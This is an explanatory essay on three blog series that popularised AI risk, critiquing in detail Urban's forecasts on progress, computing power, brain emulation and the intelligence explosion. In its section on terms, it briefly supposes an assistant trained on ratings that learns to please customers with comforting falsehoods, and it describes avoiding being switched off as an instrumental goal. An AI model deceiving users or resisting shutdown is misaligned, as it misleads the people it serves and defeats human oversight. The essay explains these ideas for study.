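# Long-form blog series that introduced AI risk to broad online readerships

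## What the series are and what a reader needs to know first

Between 2015 and 2024, three series of online essays introduced many people outside the field to the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous, perhaps to everyone alive. Tim Urban wrote the first, two long posts on his blog Wait But Why, in January 2015. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the second, the "most important century" series, on his blog Cold Takes in 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, published the third, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. All three wrote for newcomers, explaining ideas that had circulated for years among philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers.

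The series are somewhere between a book and a magazine article in form. Anyone can read them free, on web pages that link to one another. The prose is conversational, and drawings and charts make part of the argument. Knowledge at Wharton introduced Wait But Why as a quirky blog illustrated with stick figures. None of the three series went through a publisher or a journal's referees. Friends and colleagues reviewed them instead. Karnofsky, for example, thanks ten "beta readers" by name for telling him which passages made no sense to them.

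Bloggers can also revise or add to a series after publishing it. After Urban's second post went up, the engineer Eric Drexler wrote to him that one of its horror stories, in which tiny self-copying machines eat all life on Earth, was probably overblown, and Urban pasted the comment into the post. Karnofsky added two supplementary posts whose titles begin "Weak point". In each, he conceded that the main series had said too little about a step in the argument.

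These works are long enough for later parts to depend on earlier ones. In his second post, Urban considers what a machine far smarter than any person would do. That question would hold little interest for someone who doubts such a machine is possible, so he opens the post by reviewing the first one. Karnofsky wrote a roadmap showing what each post contributes and ended each piece with a link to the next. Aschenbrenner meant each of his essays to stand alone but urged people to read them all.

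### The three series and their sources

Urban started Wait But Why with Andrew Finn in 2013, according to Y Combinator (2018). He did not set out to write a series about AI. He explained in a note at the top of Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015) that the post had taken three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading, and that he split it in two because it had grown "outrageously long". The first part of Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), "The Road to Superintelligence", appeared on 22 January, and the second, "Our Immortality or Extinction", followed later that month. The essay is 23,532 words long, or about an hour and a half of reading, according to a count on Product Hunt.

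Urban wrote for people who had never thought about AI. In the second part (Wait But Why, 2015), he sorted opinion about AI into camps and put most of the public in the "I Like to Think About Other Things Camp". One of his stated aims was to move readers out of that camp, even if only to complete uncertainty. He recommended three books to readers who wanted more: *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he called the most rigorous treatment of the dangers; James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which he called the best overview; and *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which he found controversial and a lot of fun. Urban drew most of his account of what could go wrong from Bostrom, and took much of his case that AI would advance quickly, along with nearly all of the hopeful half, from Kurzweil.

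Karnofsky came to AI through charity work. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy, which makes riskier grants. By the time of Spencer Greenberg's podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, he was working for the AI company Anthropic. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he recalled that Open Philanthropy was committing large amounts of money and talent because of a belief that nobody had properly written down. The reasoning was scattered across conversations, whiteboards and shared documents, so Open Philanthropy set up a team to put the main pieces into technical reports that a sceptic could attack. Karnofsky wrote the series to show interested laypeople how these reports fitted together, which was hard to see because the reports were dense and each covered a separate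 topic.

Karnofsky's *"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021) is dated 30 June, and the summary page, Karnofsky's *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), is dated 24 September. The blog's opening notice, Cold Takes' *First Post* (2021), promised about ten pieces. The collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, is a little over 200 pages long and contains the roadmap, a dozen posts (one by a guest) and seven appendices. The audio version lasts four hours, according to the Cold Takes guide to the blog's AI writing. Karnofsky expected a patient and doubtful reader, and wrote that he hoped either to draw more attention to the subject or to have critics change his mind. In the acknowledgements to Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he made "few-to-no claims to originality" and credited the Open Philanthropy researchers, above all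 Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson.

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He published the series two months after he was fired and launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside it, so he had a financial stake in his forecast. The series has an introduction and five parts, the third split into four essays. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) gives its length as 165 pages and about 50,000 words.

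By 2024 few readers needed to be told that AI mattered. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote *Situational Awareness* for people who followed the news but, in his view, still underrated AI. He complained of stock analysts who thought the boom was near its peak and of pundits who saw only hype. He announced the series on his blog in an investor's language, writing that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". His sourcing is the hardest of the three to check. Urban gave a reading list and Karnofsky pointed to published reports, while Aschenbrenner listed his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

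The three series share more sources than their styles suggest. Urban's reading list includes a paper by Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-run future. Karnofsky names Shulman first among the people his thinking comes from, and Aschenbrenner thanks both Shulman and Karnofsky. Urban draws on Bostrom's ideas throughout his posts, and Karnofsky calls those ideas very influential. If a reader finds that the three series broadly agree, that agreement therefore does not come from three independent sources.

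Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an earlier web series of several hundred blog posts known as the Sequences. They appeared first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, a site he started. Most of the posts are about reasoning, such as how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief and how people talk themselves into things. AI recurs as the case where a mistake would do the most harm, and several posts argue that human values are too complex to fit into a short instruction. Newcomers had to learn a private vocabulary and follow links back through dozens of older posts, so the audience was narrow, mostly programmers, futurists and people interested in probability and philosophy. Urban quotes Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky acknowledges him, but neither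 asks readers to learn a new way of reasoning before they get to AI.

### The terms they use

*Narrow AI*, which Urban calls ANI, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or finding routes. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI about as capable as a person across intellectual tasks, so the same system could learn chess, draft a contract and work out why an experiment had failed. The boundary between them has never been sharp. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that experts have simultaneously argued that AGI is decades away and that it is already here, citing reports that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Aschenbrenner uses school ages as a rough scale, putting GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at about the level of a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, at that of a bright high-school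 student.

*Superintelligence*, which Urban abbreviates as ASI, means AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. He distinguishes the speed of thought from its quality, and considers an advantage in quality much more important. A machine that thought as people do but a million times faster would get through a decade of human thought in about five minutes. But a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster, he writes, still could not assemble an intricate model with a set of tools, because it lacks the necessary faculties for planning and abstract thought. He supposes that a superintelligence would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond the chimpanzee, or much further.

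The usual account of how AI might get that far is the *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so capability rises ever faster. The idea goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design a better machine than itself, which could then design a better one again. Miessler's *What the Singularity Actually Means* gives this loop as the reason people expect the change to come all at once. Good also wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Urban repeats the phrase "last invention" without the condition, though most of his second post is about whether anyone could meet it.

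The self-improvement loop speeds up only if the machines' ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose, for illustration, that the first improved system takes a year to build and each new one takes half as long as the one before. The waits are then 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the total never passes two years, however many generations there are. If instead each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last, and the machines' added intelligence doesn't make up the difference, the waits become 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, and there is no intelligence explosion. Urban reports a similar objection from doubters, who hold that each step towards intelligence is exponentially harder than the last.

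*Takeoff* is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. According to Urban, Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The longer it takes, the more chance people have to notice and correct a fault. A fault discovered after six weeks would be found too late in a three-day takeoff, but with plenty of time to correct it in a thirty-year one. The labels can mislead readers who move between the series. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make ten years of progress in AI methods in a year or less. He presents this as alarmingly quick, but a takeoff that lasted most of a year would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

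The next few terms describe what an AI system is trying to achieve. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a step towards that. Urban uses humans as an example. If evolution gave us the final goal of passing on our genes, then staying alive is an instrumental goal because we must survive to reproduce, and we use seat belts and antibiotics to help us stay alive. Agents with different final goals can have the same instrumental ones. A machine built to cure malaria and a machine built to calculate the digits of pi would both make more progress with more computing power, and neither could continue if somebody switched it off.

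Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, the pi machine could outthink every living mathematician and still have no goal except producing more digits. The thesis contradicts the common and comforting assumption that a sufficiently clever machine would see that its goal was silly and pick a better one. Predicting which goals real systems will have, or how likely a bad one is, requires separate argument.

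*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Suppose a company wants a helpful assistant and trains it on customers' ratings. If comforting falsehoods earn high ratings, the training may produce a system that aims to please customers rather than help them. Neither the company nor the system is malicious, and Urban insists that people who warn about AI do not have the evil robots of films in mind. A dictator using a perfectly obedient AI is an example of misuse, a separate problem in which the system does exactly what its owner wants.

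Urban calls the two possibilities "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI, terms that were already falling out of use. Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, explained that the institute had begun to talk of "alignment" because "Friendly AI" made people think of C-3PO, the Star Wars robot. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) also corrected Urban's claim that a system could start out Friendly and turn Unfriendly. In the established usage, a system that does harm once it becomes powerful was Unfriendly all along but had been too weak for it to matter. The same applies to misalignment, so good behaviour from a weak system does not show that its aims are the right ones.

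An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Urban follows Bostrom in requiring that the harm be devastating and affect the whole species and all later generations. A pandemic that killed half of all people would not meet this definition if the survivors rebuilt, but a permanent world tyranny might, even if it killed no one.

Karnofsky prefers the term *transformative AI*, which avoids the comparison with human minds and means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Software that could do the work of chemists and engineers and produced a century's worth of new drugs and materials in ten years would be transformative, even if it could not follow a joke or comfort a child. It would not be AGI by Urban's definition. Because the three series measure different things, an earlier date in one does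 not by itself contradict a later date in another. Urban reports when experts expected machines to match people, Karnofsky estimates when AI will transform the world, and Aschenbrenner extrapolates a curve that marks AI progress in school ages.

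## Wait But Why on the road from faster progress to superintelligence

Part one of *The AI Revolution* starts with a joke about a graph and ends with a machine so powerful that Urban calls it a god. In between, he makes four claims of unequal strength. He argues first that progress is speeding up, then that computers will soon have the raw power of a brain, then that somebody will find a way to make them intelligent, and finally that they will surpass humans almost at once.

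The Wait But Why post opens with a stick figure on a graph of human progress over time, standing just where the line turns steeply upwards. Urban asks what it feels like to stand there. He then points out that nobody on a time graph can see what is to their right, and redraws the figure without that part of the line. The figure now stands at the end of a gentle slope, where everything probably feels normal.

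The joke addresses a doubt that most readers bring to the subject, that life does not feel as if it is about to change. Urban replies that it would feel this way whether or not change was coming. That is fair, but it also means that the feeling is no evidence for a coming change. When the website Boing Boing linked to the post, its readers quickly noticed another problem. In the discussion under *"The Road to Superintelligence," meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*, one reader asked what units the graph used for human progress, and another suggested "kiloadvances".

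### The traveller from 1750

Urban then imagines someone taking a time machine to 1750, bringing a man back to 2015 and showing him cars, video calls and a recording of musicians who played fifty years earlier. Urban supposes that the shock might kill him. The man wants to do the same to somebody else, so he fetches a person from 1500 and shows him 1750. This visitor is surprised but survives, because life changed too little between the two dates. To find someone the shock would kill, the man from 1750 would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities. A hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone who had never come across fire or language.

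Urban defines a Die Progress Unit, or DPU, as enough change that a person transported across it into the future would die of shock. He estimates that one DPU took over 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, about 12,000 years at the pace set by farming, and only a couple of hundred years at the pace set by the industrial revolution.

The story makes acceleration easy to grasp because Urban applies the same test three times and the interval shrinks each time. But he chose both ends of every interval, and he measures progress by how he imagines a visitor would react. That reaction would also depend on what the visitor saw first. A Boing Boing reader remarked that a man from 1750 who heard about today's politics and wars would just nod knowingly.

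Urban takes the explanation from Kurzweil, who says that more advanced societies advance faster because they have more knowledge and better tools. Kurzweil calls this pattern the Law of Accelerating Returns. He estimates that at the pace of the year 2000, the twentieth century's progress would have taken 20 years. By his estimate, the world made that much progress again between 2000 and 2014, and would do so again by 2021. He expects the twenty-first century to bring 1,000 times the progress of the twentieth.

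Most of these figures come from the assumption that the pace of progress doubles at regular intervals, rather than from measurement. Suppose that the pace in 2000 was fast enough to match the whole twentieth century's progress in 20 years, and that it doubles every ten years. The first century's worth of progress then takes about twelve and a half years, the next takes less than seven, and the hundred years to 2100 bring about 740 times the progress of the twentieth century. These results are close to Kurzweil's 14 years, 7 years and 1,000 times. His figures therefore do not show that progress in general has been doubling.

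Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI published the most careful response to the posts on 20 May 2015, four months after part one appeared. He quoted sentences from both posts and commented on each. He agreed with Urban in general and admitted that some of his own points were nit-picky. On acceleration, he addressed Urban's claim that far more changed between 1985 and 2015 than in the thirty years before. Urban had illustrated this with the film *Back to the Future*, in which a teenager from 1985 travels to 1955. He thought a teenager from 2015 would be much more out of place in 1985, without the internet or mobile phones. Muehlhauser warned that people dispute this claim heavily. It may be true of information technology but false of energy or transport, and he named several writers, among them the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, who argue that innovation in general has slowed.

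Aviation shows how predictions based on past progress can go wrong. A Boing Boing reader joked that futurists who looked at the progress of aircraft from 1903 to 1933 could predict flying cars and permanent settlements on Mars by the mid-1960s. A field can improve very quickly for decades and then slow down, even while others speed up.

Muehlhauser added that most of Urban's argument does not depend on who is right about this, and he was correct. The case for powerful AI requires progress in computing and AI methods, and it would hold even if cars and power stations stopped improving. The time traveller story mainly makes readers more willing to accept strange conclusions later. Urban did use it to make one forecast, that if Kurzweil is right, the world of 2030 might astonish us as much as 2015 would astonish the man from 1750. With about three years to go, a visitor from 2015 would certainly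 be startled by computers that hold conversations and write software, but he would recognise the streets, houses and aeroplanes and would be less astonished than the man from 1750.

### Why readers distrust big forecasts

Urban expects people to find all this interesting but not believe it, a reaction he writes as "nahhhhhhh". He gives three explanations for the disbelief. People think linearly, so they expect the next thirty years to bring roughly as much change as the last thirty. They also read too much into recent years. And they judge how things happen by their own experience, which covers only a short and fairly slow stretch of history.

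The point about recent years rests on Kurzweil's idea of the S-curve. A new technology improves slowly, then very quickly, then levels off as it matures, until another one takes over. Someone who looks only at the flat top of one curve will underestimate future progress. Urban thought that 1995 to 2007, the years of Google, Facebook and the first smartphones, had been a period of rapid progress and that 2008 to 2015 had been less groundbreaking. He suggested that a new growth spurt might be coming.

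He turned out to be right about that, since the rapid rise of AI began in those quieter years. But his reasoning would have looked just as good if he had been wrong. If fast years are evidence that progress is exponential and slow years are evidence that the next burst is near, no run of years can count against the theory. One of the Boing Boing readers wrote that almost all exponential growth in the real world turns out to be S-shaped, and another replied that stacking S-curves still produces exponential growth. That reply works only if a new curve always arrives in time, which has been observed in some technologies but is not a law.

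The three explanations also have a rhetorical use, because Urban explains why readers might doubt the forecast before he gives them much evidence for it. Each explanation attributes the doubt to a habit of mind, but a person can think in straight lines and still have a good reason to disbelieve a particular prediction. Urban goes further than his argument allows when he says that the reader's disbelief is "probably actually wrong" and that a truly logical person would expect historical patterns to continue, since only some do and it is hard to know which.

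### What computers found easy and what they found hard

Urban then turns to AI itself, first separating it from the robots seen in films. A robot is only a container for AI, and the AI is the computer inside it, so the voice assistant Siri is AI with no robot at all. He introduces narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as three "calibres" and spends some time on the narrow kind, with examples such as spam filters, map apps and the program that assigns a gate to an arriving plane. Readers who thought of AI as science fiction learn from these examples that they already use it every day, and the other two calibres then look like further steps in a process already under way.

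Urban says that each new narrow system "quietly adds another brick" to that road. Muehlhauser objected that most such innovations probably add nothing, because many methods succeed for a while and then turn out to be dead ends. He also corrected Urban's definition of narrow AI as equaling or beating people at its task, since plenty of narrow systems did not. In 2015, for example, computers reliably beat people at chess but not at the board game Go. Muehlhauser expected that they soon would, and less than a year later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

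Urban used Moravec's paradox, an old observation among AI researchers named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, to show how far away AGI was. Computers easily do tasks that people find hard, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, but have great difficulty with seeing and moving, which people do without effort. Evolution refined animals' eyesight over hundreds of millions of years but had no time to develop skills like chess.

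Urban uses pictures to let readers experience the brain's visual skill for themselves. He first shows a rectangle of alternating shades, which a person and a computer can describe equally well. Then he uncovers the rest of the image, and the reader immediately sees solid and see-through cylinders in three dimensions where, according to Urban, a computer would find only flat shapes. He used similar examples when he spoke to live audiences. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one of his talks at the business school discussed computers that could not recognise a letter B in a fancy font or a number 5 in a blurry photo of a front door.

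His list of hard and easy tasks has aged badly, and parts of it were already out of date when he wrote it. He called it "spectacularly difficult" to build a computer that could tell a dog from a cat, but the data-science site Kaggle had finished a public contest on that task in early 2014, and the winning program was correct about 99 per cent of the time. Computers can now also read picture books and explain what they mean, which he also listed as out of reach. Moving around in the physical world is still harder for them.

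Urban also listed language translation among the things that are "mind-numbingly easy" for computers. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that billions of dollars of effort had not produced a system as good as a mid-level human translator and that he expected this to remain true for at least another ten years. He was right about the systems of 2015, but his forecast was wrong. Well before May 2025, large language models were translating ordinary text between the major languages at about that level, though they did worse in languages with little written material to learn from.

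### The hardware argument

After showing that AGI would be difficult, Urban argues that one requirement, computing power, is nearly met. An AI system as intelligent as a brain, he says, will need the brain's computing capacity, which he measures in calculations per second (cps). Kurzweil had estimated this by taking a specialist's figure for one part of the brain and scaling it up by weight. For example, if a region that makes up a hundredth of the brain's weight performs 10<sup>14</sup> cps, the whole brain would perform 10<sup>16</sup>. Urban admits that this sounds "a little iffy", but reports that Kurzweil repeated it for different regions and always got about 10<sup>16</sup>, or 10 quadrillion. Other estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ from this one by several orders of magnitude.

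The world's fastest supercomputer in 2015, China's Tianhe-2, could already do 34 quadrillion calculations per second (cps). But it cost $390 million, filled 720 square metres and used 24 megawatts of power, while a brain uses 20 watts. So Urban follows Kurzweil in asking how much computing $1,000 will buy. In 2015 it bought 10 trillion cps, a thousandth of the brain's capacity. The same money had bought a trillionth in 1985, a billionth in 1995 and a millionth in 2005. Urban concludes that an affordable computer would match the brain by 2025.

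Going from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> requires a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, so parity in ten years means a doubling every year. Yet Urban cites Moore's Law in support, which he describes as a doubling about every two years. That gives only five doublings by 2025, a 32-fold gain. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> cps in 2025, some 3 per cent of a brain, and parity would come around 2035. The four dates in Urban's series fit a yearly doubling, so his extrapolation is consistent with Kurzweil's graph but not with Moore's Law as he describes it.

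The starting point has another problem. Tianhe-2 cost $390 million and performs 34 quadrillion cps, or about 87 billion cps per $1,000. That is less than a hundredth of the figure Urban gives for an ordinary $1,000 machine. Part of the gap comes from the cost of connecting and housing a supercomputer. Much of the rest comes from what counts as a calculation. Engineers rate supercomputers on arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, and a cheap graphics chip scores far higher on shorter ones.

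This matters even more for anyone checking the forecast, because chip makers have since moved to numbers with very few bits for AI. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999, not including the rest of the computer. It is rated at a peak of about 56 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and about 1,800 trillion on 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values. The 4-bit rating assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip.

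| What about $1,000 buys | Operations per second | Share of 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Urban's figure for 2015 | 1.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.1% |
| 2025, if it doubles every two years | 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3.2% |
| 2025, if it doubles every year | 1.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 100% |
| 2025 graphics card, 32-bit numbers | 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.6% |
| 2025 graphics card, 4-bit numbers, zeros skipped | 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 18% |

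The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of nearly 180 for 32-bit numbers and between five and six for 4-bit ones. Nvidia was still selling the same generation of cards in early 2026, by which time Urban's curve had doubled again. The fairest test of the trend is a comparison within one number format. In 2015 Nvidia's Titan X also cost $999 and had a rated peak of between 6 and 7 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Peak 32-bit speed at that price therefore rose eight- or ninefold in ten years, doubling roughly every three years, which is slower than Moore's Law as Urban states it.

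Muehlhauser questioned whether parity mattered at all. An AGI might work very differently from a brain, as a plane works differently from a bird, and a good design might need much less computing power. He wrote that the more computing power people have, "the dumber (less efficient) our AGI design can afford to be". This describes what happened much better than the $1,000 brain does. AI companies made their progress by spending many millions of dollars to train fairly simple designs on enormous numbers of chips in data centres, without waiting for desktop computers to get cheaper. Urban was right that growing computing power would drive AI forward, but Kurzweil's measure was little help in predicting when this would happen, partly because it covers only the cost of running a mind, not of making one.

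Some copies of the post contain numerical errors. Gizmodo Australia republished part one with permission but lost the superscripts, so the brain's capacity appears as "1016" calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶. ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命*, a Japanese translation made with ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL, has the same error and also gives 10 quadrillion as a Japanese number ten times too large.

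### Copying the brain, imitating evolution and self-improvement

Raw computing power does not make a machine intelligent, and Urban admits that nobody knows how to do that. He explains three possible strategies with a joke about a student who sits next to a cleverer one. The student can copy the other's answers, copy the way he studies, or get the test to take itself. The joke makes the strategies easy to remember, but Urban does not support his claim that, far-fetched as they are, "at some point, one of them will work".

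One approach Urban describes is to copy the brain. In the mild version, researchers find out how the brain works and use its methods, which Urban says optimistic estimates put at 2030. Muehlhauser suspected that "approximately zero neuroscientists" believed that date. The extreme version is whole brain emulation, in which researchers slice a brain into thin layers, scan them, reconstruct the brain as a three-dimensional model and run it on a computer. Urban writes that if the brain had belonged to a dying man named Jim, the computer would wake up as "Jim (?)", but apart from the question mark he doesn't address whether it would really be Jim.

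Urban uses a false example to argue that brain emulation is plausible. His text reads that "we've not yet just recently been able to emulate" the brain of a 1mm flatworm with 302 neurons. He then invokes exponential progress to suggest that after the worm, an ant might come before long, then a mouse, and suddenly a human brain would seem much more plausible. Muehlhauser quoted the claim without the words "not yet" and replied, "No we haven't." Urban also misidentifies the animal, which is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, not a flatworm.

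The garbled wording looks like the remains of a correction. Urban most likely wrote that nobody had yet emulated the worm, then heard that someone had, crossed out "not yet" and added "just recently". Copying the text without the strikethrough would have run the two versions together. If so, the edit replaced a true statement with a false one. It was not a response to Muehlhauser, because the muddled sentence already appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a blog post that reproduced long extracts on 8 April, six weeks before his reply. Later copies keep the sentence, followed by the line about having conquered the worm. ChatGPT Lab reprints the English unchanged, and the Japanese beside it says that scientists have only just succeeded.

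They have not succeeded since, either. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the worm's neurons for decades, as The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* explains, and more recently have learned which genes each of its cells uses. But a map of the wiring is not enough to reproduce what the worm does. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists attempts at a simulation from the University of Oregon in about 1997, Sony, Hiroshima University and the OpenWorm project, and says that all of them failed. It adds that every five years or so somebody promises a complete worm within a decade. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* is much more hopeful about simulating the worm, but still calls the emulation of a human brain "a long way off".

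Claims about larger animals have had similar problems. The company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly walking, and The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga was unimpressed. Eon had trained parts of the system to walk like a fly, and Turaga pointed out that a random network might have walked just as well after the same training. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and said that the simulation was not a full copy of a fly.

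Even if the worm's brain had been emulated, exponential progress would not have brought human brain emulation as close as Urban hoped. He wrote that the human brain has 100 billion neurons. Muehlhauser corrected this to 86 billion, citing a newer counting technique, but the difference barely affects the argument. A human brain has about 285 million times as many neurons as the worm, which is 28 doublings, or 56 years at one doubling every two years. That is also only true if computing power is the only obstacle. Muehlhauser thought it would probably not be the obstacle at all, because scanning and knowledge of the brain would lag far behind it.

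Urban mentions the most successful idea in this part of the post, the artificial neural network, in passing as an example of a computer design that imitates the brain. The network starts by guessing at random, for example when trying to recognize handwritten letters. The connections that produced a guess become stronger if it is right and weaker if it is wrong, until the network is good at the task. Muehlhauser doubted that this was a good example of the insights AGI would need, because such networks go back to the 1940s and resemble the brain "only in the most basic sense".

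Urban was right about the resemblance between neural networks and the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces these networks back to the perceptron, a 1958 machine whose units were only loosely based on neurons, and quotes the neurobiologist Mac Shine on how much more complex a living cell is than a node. But much larger neural networks, trained on huge quantities of text and images, took AI from spam filters to systems that can talk, program and prove theorems, without needing a breakthrough in neuroscience. Urban had described the method that worked, but he classed it as a form of copying the brain, a strategy that did not succeed.

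Imitating evolution was a weaker suggestion. In a genetic algorithm, computers attempt a task, the best performers "breed" by combining halves of their programs, and the process repeats over many generations. Urban thinks people could beat natural evolution at this because they could aim directly for intelligence, discard useless mutations and skip problems such as how cells get their energy, but he admits that it might not be fast enough. One Boing Boing reader gave up on the post at this point, objecting that genetic algorithms are among the less efficient ways to search for a solution. Developers of the leading models have not bred them in this way. Evolutionary search has a supporting role, for instance in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), where a language model proposes changes to a program and the system keeps the variants that score best.

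Urban thought the last approach, which he described as getting the test to take itself, might be the most promising. People would build a computer mainly to research AI and change its own code, then leave it to improve itself. Later in the post he said that "most of our current models for getting to AGI" work this way. Muehlhauser asked, "They do? Says who?" He expected self-improvement to take a machine from AGI to superintelligence, but thought human engineers would do most of the work of reaching AGI, probably until shortly before it arrived. He added that almost nobody in 2015 was working directly on a system that could improve itself in the way an intelligence explosion requires.

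Muehlhauser's account fits the following decade well, because people designed the networks, gathered the data and ran the experiments. It fits the present less well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Urban therefore deserves more credit for foresight than Muehlhauser gave him, though the process looks different from the one Urban described. AI systems mostly help people build and train the next model rather than rewriting themselves alone, and people still decide which models to train and how much computing power to use.

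### From the village idiot to 170,000 times smarter

Urban rejects the idea that people and machines of equal intelligence might then live side by side ("Oh actually not at all"). He argues that a machine with human intelligence would still have advantages over humans. It would not get tired, and its owners could upgrade it, give it more memory or copy what one machine had learned to all the others. It would also be faster, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2015 ran at 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times as fast.

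The advantages of copying and sharing are real and important, but the speed comparison is misleading. A processor's cycle is one small step in a calculation, and a brain has billions of neurons working at the same time. By Urban's own figures, the parts of a $1,000 computer run 10 million times faster than a brain's, yet the whole computer performs only a thousandth as many calculations per second. A machine that needed all its extra speed to make up for having fewer parts would think no faster than a person.

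Two drawings then explain why superintelligence would take everyone by surprise. The first shows how people usually picture intelligence, with animals at the bottom and a wide gap between the dimmest human and Albert Einstein. The second, which Urban takes from Bostrom, puts the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point, with a long empty stretch beyond them. On the first scale, AI would spend a long time within the human range, and everybody would see superintelligence coming. On the second, it would look like a clever animal, then briefly like a stupid person, and would pass Einstein before anyone could react. Urban relies so heavily on the drawings that parts of the argument are missing from Gizmodo Australia's version, which has none. There, nothing follows his statement that people see the range of intelligence "kind of like this".

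The second drawing is a useful reminder that differences in human intelligence that seem large to us could be tiny by some wider standard, since all humans have much the same brain. But the line has no units, so a short distance on it could take a long time to cross. Chess programs were beating amateurs in the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. On Aschenbrenner's rough scale of school ages, language models took four years to go from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. Their progress also did not follow a single line, since they could answer questions on more law and medicine than any one person could while still making mistakes a child would not. Progress through the human range has been quick by historical standards, but slow enough for people to observe.

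Before describing the intelligence explosion, Urban assures readers that everything that follows is "real science and real forecasts" from some of the most respected thinkers and scientists. In his scenario, an AI system reaches the understanding of a four-year-old child after decades of work. Within an hour, it produces a theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics, which physicists have never managed to do. Ninety minutes later, it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

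No experiment or calculation supports that number. Nobody has a unit of intelligence in which one mind could be 170,000 times another, so "enormously" would have been more accurate. Urban also remarks that we have no word for an IQ of 12,952. IQ scores compare people with other people. The average is 100 and a score of 130 is higher than about 98 per cent of the population, so a score of 12,952 would be more than 850 standard deviations above average, and nobody has ever come close to that. It is also only about 130 times the average score, which doesn't match the figure of 170,000. Urban may have meant the odd precision as a joke, but it is easy to take literally because it comes straight after a promise of real science.

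The promise covers very different kinds of statement. The speed of a neuron is a measurement. The ideas that a machine might improve itself and that this could happen fast are serious hypotheses. The scenario in which an AI goes from a four-year-old's understanding to solving physics within an hour is an invention, and Urban introduces it only with "this could happen". He had just told readers not to try to tell such statements apart, and those new to the subject had no means of doing so.

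Muehlhauser objected to the story because much knowledge comes from dealing with the world, not from thinking faster. Sometimes a learner has to wait for a slow natural process, and even a one-second experiment would be slow for a machine that thinks this fast. A machine might write down a beautiful theory of physics in an hour, but physicists already have candidate theories and lack the experiments to decide between them. Similarly, a machine would have to wait for a factory to make it better chips.

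He also pointed out that a very fast takeoff was a minority view. Urban had written that "many of the thinkers in this field" thought it likely, which was true but incomplete. In his second Wait But Why post, Urban added that the median expert in the survey behind his 2040 date for AGI saw only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. People who stopped after part one would have thought that experts expected an intelligence explosion in hours or days.

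The same post repeats the idea with a staircase where each species stands one step above the next. Urban suggests that a machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to ours, but only hours per step once it is two steps above us, and that ten steps above us it might climb four steps every second. As with the village idiot and Einstein, Urban assumes the conclusion by taking for granted that each step makes the next one easier.

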